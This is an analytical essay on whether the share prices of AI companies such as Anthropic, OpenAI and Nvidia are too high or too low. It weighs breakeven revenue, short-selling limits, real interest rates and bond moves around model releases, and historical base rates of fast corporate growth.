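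Slow growth only partly explains the $144 billion figure. At 15 times profit, a company earning $89 billion in 2035 would be worth about $1.3 trillion then, or $550 billion today at a 10% discount rate. The drop from $550 billion to $144 billion has to come from heavy losses and investment before 2035, or from a low estimate of the company's value afterwards. Adding either assumption to slow growth is very pessimistic for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The $1.1 trillion scenario is much closer to the market value, and happens to match Anthropic's basic value at its offer price of $83 a share.

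New Constructs sells stock research to investors, and calling a famous company's listing the most ridiculous of the year is good advertising. The banks that sold Anthropic's shares had a larger financial interest in the opposite conclusion. Knowing about these interests doesn't help much in deciding whether 20% or 36% is the better guess, a choice that changes the valuation almost eightfold.

### Phalippou's doubt about forecasting at all

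Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, wrote the November 2026 essay *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion? My Valuation Is Under $1 Billion*. He offers no cash-flow model for his figure, and he thinks the models behind the trillion-dollar figures are of little use.

Phalippou accepts valuation in some cases. A private equity firm that buys a whole company writes a business plan, works out the most it can pay while still earning its target return, and can later compare the results with the plan. Forecasts may also work for an established electricity company. But the leading AI company can change within months, and he asks what evidence would let anyone put meaningful probabilities on Anthropic's profits decades from now.

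He does work backwards from the price once, calculating that at 25 times earnings, a $1.4 trillion company needs $56 billion of yearly profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. This makes the price look easier to justify than Damodaran's method does, because it leaves out the return shareholders want while they wait for that profit. If they have to wait ten years and want 10% a year, the required revenue rises to about $725 billion.

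Phalippou also doubts that the companies building the models will keep much of the money AI earns, because rivals' models are nearly as good and suppliers are powerful. Anthropic expects about $452 billion of its computing commitments to fall due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, compared with current annual revenue of $68 billion, so Anthropic must grow quickly just to pay for capacity it has already ordered.

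A value under $1 billion is hard to take literally, because Anthropic had $114 billion in cash before its listing. If the argument about forecasting is right, it also undermines the claim that $1.4 trillion is too much. Someone who can't put probabilities on the outcomes has good reason not to buy, but can't know that the buyers are wrong.

### Why investors might overpay for years

If careful investors can see that prices are too high, their selling should bring prices down. Critics therefore need to explain both why buyers are too hopeful and why sceptics' selling doesn't correct the price.

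A common explanation for the hope is extrapolation, the habit of projecting recent growth too far ahead. Researchers have also found it in forecasts for many other companies. If Anthropic's revenue had grown as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, it would have reached $28 billion instead of $17 billion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that revenue would not keep growing "at comparable rates", in a passage that the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) quotes in *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*. But Coatue's cautious January forecast was too low, and it was even further off than the extrapolated figure.

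Profits can mislead in the same way. Chip makers count spending on data centres as revenue immediately, while the companies that build the centres spread the cost over several years. Damodaran thinks this timing difference has raised total American corporate profits and supported share prices. Anyone who projects those profits forward assumes that the building boom will continue.

Sceptics who own no shares can act on their opinion only by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. Edward Miller's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) explains how prices can end up too high when short selling is difficult. Suppose 100 investors can each afford one share, and their estimates of its value are spread evenly between $50 and $150. If there are only 20 shares, the 20 most optimistic investors buy them and the price is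 about $130, even though the average estimate is $100. If the estimates spread out to between $0 and $200, the price rises to about $160, although the average estimate is still $100. If pessimists can borrow 30 shares and sell them, optimists have to hold 50 shares in total and the price falls to about $100.

Before its listing, Anthropic was close to Miller's extreme case. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes private trading in July that implied a value of $1.2 trillion when almost no owner was willing to sell. Short selling was practically impossible. Even after the small public offering in November, there were few shares for optimists to compete over.

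Miller's argument works only if some buyers ignore the pessimists' absence. A careful buyer would realise that the price reflects mostly optimists' opinions and would offer less. The argument also fits large, long-listed companies less well, because their shares are usually easy to borrow.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave a different explanation in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), which applies even when shares are easy to borrow. Arbitrageurs, the professionals who trade against prices they think are wrong, mostly use other people's money. Suppose a fund has $100 from its clients and sells short $100 of shares that it thinks are worth $50. If the share price rises 60%, the fund has lost $60, although by its own estimate the bet is now better. The clients can't tell whether the manager is early or mistaken, so many withdraw their money. The fund then has to buy the shares back at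 the high price, which pushes the price up further. Managers who foresee this make smaller bets from the start.

Tesla's short sellers had a similar experience in 2020. Tesla's shares rose more than eightfold that year, so someone who had sold short $100 of them at the start had lost over $700 by the end. S3 Partners, a company that tracks short selling, estimated the short sellers' total losses at about $40 billion, more than Tesla's revenue for the year. By its figures, short positions shrank from almost a fifth of the freely traded shares to about 6%. Short sellers close their positions by buying shares, so investors who had bet that Tesla was too expensive were buying its shares during the steepest part of the rise.

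These losses don't show that Tesla was overpriced when the short sellers made their bets. At the end of 2019 the stock traded at 3 times sales and about $28 a share, adjusted for later splits. Even at its low around the end of 2022, the price was more than three times that. Even short sellers with unlimited money and patience would have lost, so many of them were probably wrong about what Tesla was worth in 2019.

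In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, fund managers who thought companies were investing too much in AI outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points, according to Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*. The question was about companies' spending rather than share prices. Managers who think the shares are too expensive can sell the ones they own, but to bet against them further, they would have to sell short and risk losses like those of Tesla's short sellers.

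### The difficulty of testing the theory

A theory in which prices can stay wrong for years is hard to test against any single price. Critics can call a fall in Anthropic's shares a correction and a rise a sign that the delusion has grown. Damodaran admits there seems to be no way to time such corrections. In 2019 he suggested that the correction in online advertising might be so gradual that investors wouldn't call it one.

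Any test of whether a price is too high needs an estimate of the fair price, so a surprising result may only mean that the estimate was poor. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. It applies equally to people who defend the prices, since they too can always adjust the growth or uncertainty they assume.

Some parts of the critics' case can be tested. If Miller's effect is holding up Anthropic's price, the shares should fall when staff and early investors become free to sell, even without bad news and even though everyone knows the date in advance. The aggregate sum can be checked against AI revenue, which should reach about $340 billion by late 2027 and $455 billion a year later if it grows at a steady rate from $250 billion to $5 trillion. Revenue well below those figures would support the critics, but matching them for a few years would be only weak evidence against the critics,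 because growth in a new industry is usually fastest at the start.

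## The case that the prices are too low

Today's AI share prices can look low to someone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Economists who study this possibility often use 30% annual growth as a benchmark, which would raise yearly world output from about $120 trillion to roughly $1,650 trillion in ten years. Anthropic's basic market capitalisation requires revenue of about $880 billion by then, or about 0.05% of that output.

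On this view, investors are pricing AI as another large technology industry and giving little weight to anything bigger.

### Working back from Nvidia's price

*The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (Todd, May 2024) used Nvidia's share price to estimate how much AI revenue investors expected. Todd calculated that to justify the price, Nvidia would need to sell about $180 billion of AI chips a year at its margins of the time, or $200 billion by 2027. Other hardware and electricity would add 80% to the cost of the chips, and the companies renting them would spend at least another 40% on staff. Sales of AI software would therefore have to reach $500 billion a year before 2028 to cover costs, or $800 billion to earn normal profits.

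Todd thought these figures were high compared with AI revenue in 2024 but low if AI might start to automate a large fraction of jobs before 2030. Commenters objected that many other forecasts would fit the same price, and he agreed that he had described one plausible scenario.

Nvidia's revenue grew faster than analysts had forecast. One of Todd's commenters had quoted forecasts of $138 billion for the whole company in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January 2026. Data-centre revenue alone was near $200 billion that year, according to AlphaStreet. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from its newest chips through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

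Software revenue is further behind. Damodaran's estimate of $250 billion for all AI products and services in November 2026 is half of the $500 billion Todd said the industry would need to cover its costs. Some delay is normal, because a data centre uses its chips for several years. But Nvidia's customers have bought far more chips than Todd assumed, so by his ratios they now need more than that.

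Some professional investors also thought Nvidia was too cheap, without assuming that AI would transform the economy. Rogelberg (2024) reported that James Anderson, an early backer of Amazon and Tesla, thought Nvidia could be worth more than $10 trillion in the most optimistic outcome. The Information reported that a UBS valuation model later put Nvidia at $22 trillion, when its market capitalisation was $4.46 trillion. On Damodaran's assumptions, Nvidia would need about $3 trillion of yearly revenue after five years, at a 53% margin, to be worth $22 trillion.

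Despite Nvidia's higher sales, shareholders who bought after its first big rise have gained little so far. The company was worth $3.1 trillion in July 2024 and $3.6 trillion in late 2026. The later value is 30 times its fiscal 2026 profit of $120 billion, which is ordinary for a large technology company.

### Pricing AI like a search engine

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 forum post, used the valuations of three private companies to argue that investors expected AI to be no more transformative than the search engine. It was partly a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. Investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. Safe Superintelligence had promised to sell nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than people.

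According to the post, if all three had similar chances of building such an AI, that chance could explain only a small part of OpenAI's price. The rest had to come from ChatGPT's popularity and the hope of a business like Facebook's. If success were worth $100 trillion to a company's shareholders, a price of $32 billion would imply a chance of success of about 1 in 3,000, ignoring the time they would have to wait.

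The post also predicted that investors would force AI companies to turn towards profit within 12 to 18 months, which would slow their research. This was partly right. OpenAI has since forecast $102 billion of yearly advertising revenue by 2030, according to The Information, much as the post predicted. But OpenAI's investors still tolerate very large losses, and Anthropic multiplied its revenue by selling to businesses, which the post had predicted would be the hard route.

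The scenario it criticised made more accurate financial forecasts. According to the post, *AI 2027* projected that OpenAI would reach a valuation of $1 trillion on $26 billion of revenue about a year later. In spring 2026, OpenAI's actual valuation was $852 billion and its revenue run-rate was $24 billion.

Anthropic's basic market capitalisation is now 24 times its 2025 valuation, so investors priced the company too low in 2025. But the increase is weak evidence that they have begun to price in transformative AI, because fast-growing sales to businesses can explain most of it.

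### The interest-rate test

Share prices mix beliefs about AI's effects with beliefs about which companies will profit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed looking instead at real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in the future. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so long-term real rates should rise.

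The simplest version of their argument is a standard formula in economics:

**real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption ÷ willingness to shift spending between years**

Impatience is the yearly return people would want even if their income never changed, and it includes the chance that they won't be alive to spend the money. If impatience is 1% and willingness to shift spending is 1, the real rate is 2% when growth is 1% a year and 31% when growth is 30%. Someone who will consume 30% more next year gets less satisfaction from an extra dollar then, so on these assumptions they need about $1.31 back to lend a dollar today. A 5% yearly chance of human extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the rate.

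Chow and his co-authors tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The link was statistically significant in nearly every version of the test, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The main sample left out surveys in which expected growth had moved by more than half a point, so applying the result to growth of 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

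Real rates in late 2026 are high by recent standards but far below 31%. Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) puts the ten-year rate on inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.95% in early December, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026) reports that an auction in September produced the highest rate since 2008.

The 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% in March 2026, when Halperin discussed it in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He says investors don't seem to expect explosive growth with any strong confidence, and he attributes much of the rate's rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Borrowing to build data centres has probably added to the rise, but companies can borrow for that reason without anyone expecting 30% growth.

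The table applies the formula's logic to a ten-year bond to show how confident investors would have to be before rates looked unusual. It assumes ordinary growth of 1.5% a year, with some chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years.

| Chance of 30% growth from year six | Ten-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 16.0% |

Even a 25% chance adds only two percentage points, because a safe bond is most valuable in the futures where people are still relatively poor. The actual rate of 2.95% would fit a chance of about 6%, or no chance at all if ordinary growth were 2% instead of 1.5%. The test is good evidence that bond investors aren't confident of explosive growth within ten years, but it can't distinguish investors who ignore the possibility from those who give it a 10% chance.

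Higher real rates also raise breakeven revenue, unless investors expect faster growth too. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year government yields between February and September 2026 came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for changes in interest rates when investors learned something about AI. The current version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then repeated this with 15 days on each side. Many releases came close together, so they used a regression to separate the overlapping periods.

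Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The decline started before the release and lasted about six weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme was 3.9% for the shorter period and 13.2% for the longer one.

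They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the corresponding probabilities were 0.7% and 4%, and didn't change significantly around the second. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 didn't clearly respond to either group.

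This suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI progress, but they react in the opposite direction from what the interest-rate test predicts for news that transformative AI is closer. In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors started with such a high estimate and lowered it with each release, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

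Other economists have suggested ways good AI news could lower rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern.

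Inequality could also push interest rates down while the economy booms. If AI enriches shareholders and workers fear for their wages, workers may save more in safe bonds. Blockworks quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca had argued in an earlier paper that a race to own AI before it replaces labour would push rates up.

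A follow-up study offers a little support for the inequality explanation. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Closed models seem more likely to concentrate the gains among a few companies' owners. But there were so few releases of each kind that the difference could easily have another cause.

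Even the basic link between growth and rates has exceptions. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and his co-authors accept one version of this objection. If AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may be as valuable to a rich society as to a poor one, and people would then have no reason to save less.

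### Why shareholders might not pay for transformative AI

Share prices can be low even if investors think transformative AI is likely, because those investors may expect to gain little from it as shareholders.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of creating transformative AI, which would make the business worth $100 trillion. Multiplying the two adds $10 trillion to its value today. But suppose the shares become worthless in half of the futures where it succeeds, because governments seize or heavily tax the company or the AI kills everyone. In the other half, competition and wage bargaining could pass 80% of the gains to customers and workers, which would leave $1 trillion.

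Money may also matter less. If everyone is ten times richer, an extra dollar might bring a tenth as much satisfaction, so shareholders would value the remaining $1 trillion as they value $100 billion today. These numbers are invented, but they show how three ordinary doubts could together remove 99% of the value. Some investors might instead pay more for AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI.

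Faster growth can even lower share prices across the market, because it raises the rate at which investors discount profits. As in the breakeven formula, a steadily growing company's value depends on the gap between the discount rate and growth. If impatience is 3% and growth rises from 2% to 4%, the effect on prices depends on people's willingness to shift spending between years. If that willingness is 0.5, the discount rate rises from 7% to 11% and shares fall from 20 to 14 times yearly payouts. If it is 2, the discount rate rises only from 4% to 5% and shares rise from 50 to 100 times payouts. Economists disagree about which value is closer to the truth.

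Chow and colleagues gave several of these reasons for treating bonds as better evidence than shares. They also pointed out that a company that isn't publicly traded might build transformative AI, though Anthropic's listing has made that less of a problem.

In their original 2023 post, Chow and colleagues concluded that low real rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. If markets are wrong, an investor could profit by selling borrowed ten-year inflation-linked bonds and buying them back after rates rise. If the real rate rose from 2.95% to 6% soon afterwards, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years would fall by about 25%.

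The investor would profit once other people started to expect transformative AI, whether or not the technology arrived. But that could take years, and the bet loses money if rates fall in the meantime. Funds that bet clients' money also risk withdrawals. Someone who expects extinction has even less to gain, because the profits are useful only if they come early enough to spend.

### One price, many dates

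A high share price can't show when investors expect transformative AI, because a small chance of early success can be worth as much as a large chance of late success. For example, a company might be worth $10 trillion if it builds transformative AI and nothing otherwise. If investors require a return of 10% a year, its shares are worth $1 trillion today with a 16% chance of success in five years, a 26% chance in ten years or a 67% chance in twenty.

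Real companies also have ordinary sales, which makes the inference harder still.

Investors who want a date must therefore forecast it themselves, and well-informed people disagree about it. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

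The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Suppose an AI company would be worth $5 trillion today if investors knew that such AI was about to arrive, and $0.8 trillion if they knew it wasn't. An investor who puts the chance at 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, would pay $2.9 trillion. An investor who puts it at 20%, as Erdil does, would pay about $1.6 trillion. Anthropic's fully diluted value of $1.98 trillion is between those figures, so the first investor would consider it cheap and the second would consider it expensive.

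The order reverses if shareholders would keep little of the gains. If the company would be worth only $0.5 trillion when such AI arrived, the first investor would pay $0.65 trillion and the second $0.74 trillion.

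## How often companies have grown as fast as these prices need

Investors who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still check how fast other companies have grown. To justify Anthropic's basic market capitalisation, its annual revenue would have to grow 29% a year for ten years, from $68 billion (its third-quarter revenue times four) to about $880 billion.

Records of past growth compare whole financial years, which makes the required growth look higher. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. Reaching $880 billion in 2036 would then require growth of 33% a year, or 37% using the fully diluted share count.

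Nvidia needs less growth to justify its price. In late 2025, Damodaran's *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues* put the required rate at about 26% a year for five years. At the present share price, about 18% a year is enough, starting from revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

A price can be fair even if the company will probably fall short of the required revenue. In the earlier example of uncertain growth, Anthropic had only a 31% chance of reaching $880 billion. Base rates, which show how often something happened in comparable past cases, help judge whether the real chance is near that high.

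### Ten years of fast growth

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) is the best-known study of long-run growth. It covers all American listed companies with usable accounts at the end of each year from 1951 to 1997, about 2,900 in an average year, and measures how fast their sales and profits then grew. Only about 10% of companies grew by more than 18% a year for ten years.

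One example in the paper is a company priced at 100 times its earnings. For shareholders to earn 10% a year while that multiple falls to 20 over ten years, earnings have to grow 29.2% a year, almost exactly the rate at which Anthropic's revenue needs to grow. Roughly one company in 20 grew that fast over ten years.

The one-in-20 figure covers only companies that survived. On average, about 1,265 of the 2,900 were still there after ten years, and about 1,000 of those had made a profit in the first year, which is needed to calculate a growth rate. One in 20 of that 1,000 is 50 companies, or less than 2% of the original group. The true proportion is probably somewhat higher, because some of the missing companies were growing fast when larger companies bought them.

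Large companies grew more slowly. Chan and colleagues found that only one in ten companies in the top fifth by market value grew faster than about 16% a year over ten years, measured by either sales or profits.

They also tested whether fast growers stay fast. If luck alone decided which companies beat the median each year, about 3% would beat it five years in a row. Streaks in earnings growth were no more common than chance would produce, and even technology and drug companies showed few signs of lasting earnings growth. Competition is a likely reason, since high profits attract rivals. Sales growth did persist to some degree, so Anthropic's recent sales are some evidence about its future sales but much weaker evidence about its profits.

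Professional forecasts were little help in predicting growth. At the end of 1999, analysts expected one company in ten to raise its earnings by 40% a year or more for five years. Historically, only about one in 50 had increased its sales that fast. The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, because earnings can grow faster than sales from a low starting point, but the study found that their long-term forecasts were too optimistic in general.

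Price multiples were also poor predictors of which companies' earnings would grow quickly. Anthropic's high valuation is therefore weak evidence that its profits will grow.

### Growth from a large starting size

In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) used a longer record of American public companies, from 1950 to 2024, and grouped the companies by revenue at the start of each five-year period. They then looked for companies whose growth had matched the revenue forecasts of OpenAI and of the cloud business of Oracle, a software company that rents out data centres.

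| Starting revenue, in 2024 dollars | Five-year periods | Average growth per year | Forecast growth per year | Periods that matched it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | 18,897 | 7.0% | 108% (OpenAI, 2024 to 2029) | None |
| $8 billion to $12 billion | 4,385 | 5.7% | 75% (Oracle's cloud, 2025 to 2030) | None |
| $10 billion to $15 billion | About 3,700 | Not given | 73% (OpenAI, 2025 to 2030) | None |
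| $6.5 billion or more | Over 16,400 | Not given | 73% (OpenAI, 2025 to 2030) | None |

The standard deviation in the first group was 10.6 percentage points, so OpenAI's 108% is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. Growth that far above average would practically never happen if growth rates followed a bell curve, but Mauboussin and Callahan point out that they don't. About one in 1,000 companies grew 55% to 60% a year, which would also be practically impossible on a bell curve.

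The samples are also smaller than they look. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, and a period that starts in 2010 shares four of its five years with one that starts in 2011. A common rule is that if an event has never happened in *N* cases, its chance is probably below 3 ÷ *N*. That gives a limit of 0.016% if every period counts separately and 0.13% if each company counts once. Both limits are very low, but the second is eight times the first.

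Anthropic and OpenAI have already outgrown most of these groups. Between $6.5 billion and $15 billion, the number of periods falls roughly in proportion as starting revenue rises. If that pattern continues above $15 billion, about 1,600 periods started from $68 billion or more, and they probably came from fewer than 200 companies. That is a small sample for estimating the chance of a rare event.

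Most companies slow down as they grow, so constant growth of 29% a year is also unlikely. If Anthropic's growth slowed to 15% a year in the second five years, it would need to grow 45% a year in the first five.

### The fastest large companies

The table shows some of the fastest ten-year revenue growth on record, calculated from the companies' annual reports. The first three rows show each company's fastest ten years starting from revenue of at least $5 billion. The next two start from revenue close to Anthropic's today.

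| Company and years | Starting revenue | Revenue ten years later | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2016 to 2026 | $5.0 billion | $216 billion | 46% |
| Amazon, 2003 to 2013 | $5.3 billion | $74 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet, 2005 to 2015 | $6.1 billion | $75 billion | 28% |
| Amazon, 2012 to 2022 | $61 billion | $514 billion | 24% |
| Alphabet, 2014 to 2024 | $66 billion | $350 billion | 18% |
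| Anthropic, as its basic price requires | $68 billion | $880 billion | 29% |

Amazon and Alphabet both grew at close to 29% a year from a much smaller start. Once it had reached Anthropic's present size, even Amazon grew at only 24% a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have about $580 billion of revenue in ten years, two-thirds of what its basic price requires.

Nvidia is the best evidence that a large company can grow faster. Its revenue rose 3.5-fold in two years, from $61 billion in fiscal 2024, a size close to Anthropic's, to $216 billion in fiscal 2026. At 29% a year, that growth would take five years. Over the five years to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew 67% a year from $16.7 billion. That is not far below 73%, a rate that no company with revenue of at least $6.5 billion had reached in the record to 2024.

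But Nvidia grew by selling chips to AI companies and their cloud providers, so its growth and that of OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to one exceptional event than to three. If AI spending falls, all three companies will probably slow together.

The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison when OpenAI was reportedly forecasting that its revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. It found only seven American companies in fifty years whose revenue had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Tesla qualifies only if its revenue is rounded up, since it peaked at $97.7 billion in 2024. Nvidia grew at least as fast, from $11.7 billion in fiscal 2019 to $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025.

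Anthropic may need about two years. Its revenue is on course to rise from $4.6 billion in 2025 to about $50 billion in 2026. It would reach about $143 billion in 2027 if quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter.

### OpenAI's forecasts and results

OpenAI has published or leaked enough forecasts to compare some of them with results. Its audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Cape Fear Advisors. *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, 2026) reports that it took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Adding about $6.7 billion for the second quarter, $10 billion for the third and $12.5 billion for the fourth (a quarter of its $50 billion run-rate) gives about $35 billion for 2026, which is the estimate used in the table.

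| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result, or growth still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | $145 billion in 2029 | 61% a year for three years |
| November 2025 | $100 billion in 2027 | Revenue must nearly triple in a year |
| February 2026 | $30 billion in 2026 | About $35 billion |
| February 2026 | $62 billion in 2027 | 77% in a year |
| February 2026 | More than $280 billion in 2030 | 68% a year for four years |
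| Later in 2026 | Run-rate of $70 billion or more at year end | About $50 billion at the end of November |

OpenAI's chief executive only hinted at the $100 billion forecast, suggesting that the company could reach that figure by 2027 in a podcast interview covered by Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*. He also said that revenue was well above the reported $13 billion a year, but the audited figure for 2025 was almost exactly $13 billion. He may have been thinking of the run-rate.

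The February forecasts for 2026 and 2027 come from gentic.news' *OpenAI's Meteoric Rise* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, so they are less certain than the others. The longer-range forecast comes from Ghaffary's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026).

OpenAI has done better than cautious outsiders expected. In May 2025 FutureSearch forecast that its revenue run-rate would be $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of falling between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion about a year early. It also seems to have beaten its own February forecast for 2026, though it will probably miss the more ambitious year-end target it set later.

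These successes are weak evidence for the larger forecasts, because most of the growth those forecasts require is still ahead. The $280 billion forecast implied growth of 85% a year from 2025. After a year in which revenue rose about 2.7-fold, it still requires 68% a year for four more years, from a base of $35 billion. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on SpaceX's listing, told investors to expect SpaceX's revenue to grow from $18.7 billion in 2025 to $474 billion in 2030, according to Peers, in *Where Musk and Altman See Eye to Eye*. That is even faster growth, at 91% a year.

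If OpenAI did reach $280 billion in revenue in 2030, the remaining growth would be much easier. Its revenue would then have to grow about 18% a year to reach the $750 billion that its target valuation requires in ten years. Amazon grew at that rate for five years after its revenue reached $280 billion in 2019.

Fortune reported that Anthropic aims for close to $200 billion of yearly sales by the end of the decade, which would leave more of the growth for later. Sales would have to grow 28% a year to get from $200 billion in 2030 to $880 billion in 2036. Amazon's sales grew only about 18% a year in the six years after they passed $230 billion. Shareholders at today's price need Anthropic to beat its own goal comfortably, and many investors already expect it to.

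### Which companies are comparable

A base rate depends on the group of companies it comes from. OpenAI's forecast looks nearly impossible compared with how fast other companies with the same revenue have grown. A fairer group might contain only companies that were also growing more than 100% a year with a new technology, but there are too few of those to judge reliably how likely the forecast is.

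Gee thinks the main question about the AI companies' prices is whether past public companies are a good guide. If they are, the AI companies may struggle to raise enough money to cover their losses. If AI is a break with the past, he thinks the shares could even be cheap at today's prices. He doesn't think this would require AI that surpasses people, because present systems could take a large share of the $3 trillion to $4 trillion the world spends on white-collar services.

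The case for a break rests partly on how long the growth has lasted. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 3.2-fold a year between the end of 2023 and August 2025. That revenue then roughly tripled again by August 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's, so that sales that moved from one to the other don't count as growth. The combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

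Extending such trends has also worked well recently. According to gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026), Epoch AI projected in February 2026 that Anthropic would grow about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, which suggested that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI during the year. Anthropic did so in the second quarter.

You and Bye offer two explanations for the acceleration in 2026. It may be a single jump that began when AI became good enough at programming late in 2025. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect, raising OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold the next year. Or AI may keep passing such thresholds, each opening a new market just as the last one fills up. One company's revenue would then grow like that of several young companies in succession.

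Figures since August fit the first explanation better. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates the company's run-rate at $80 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. Together, that is $130 billion, about a quarter more than in August. At that pace revenue would grow about 2.3-fold in a year, which is exceptionally fast for companies of this size but slower than in any year since 2023. Three months of rough estimates can't establish which explanation is right, though, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity for part of that time.

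The case against a break is that the historical record, which covers 1950 to 2024, already includes companies selling many new technologies, such as computers, mobile phones and internet services. Morgan Stanley, where Mauboussin and Callahan work, made this point in a follow-up and added that most of the companies with the fastest sales growth got there by buying other companies. Growth from a company's own sales, which the AI prices mostly assume, has therefore been even rarer than the tables suggest. In the follow-up, Morgan Stanley also gave reasons for optimism about OpenAI, including the quick adoption of its products and the very fast growth of some businesses built on software and ideas.

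Selling below cost can make growth look more impressive than it is. Gee compares AI companies to Uber, whose investors increased demand by subsidising rides. This objection seems stronger for OpenAI, whose third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue, than for Anthropic, which nearly broke even.

AI companies also can't grow without data centres. Mauboussin and Callahan cite the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects. Just under half finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Projects that repeat a standard design do better, and some data centres are now built this way. But delays could hold back revenue even if customers want to buy more.

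Mauboussin and Callahan suggest starting from the base rate and adjusting it as results arrive. An invented example shows how far one good result could move it. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 companies, or 1,000 out of 2 million, would reach a target like OpenAI's. Half of those 1,000 have a year as good as OpenAI's 2026 along the way, and so do 1 in 1,000 of the companies that miss the target. About 2,500 companies then have such a year, and 500 of them, or 20%, reach the target. If 1 in 100 of the companies that miss the target had such a year, that share would be only about 2%.

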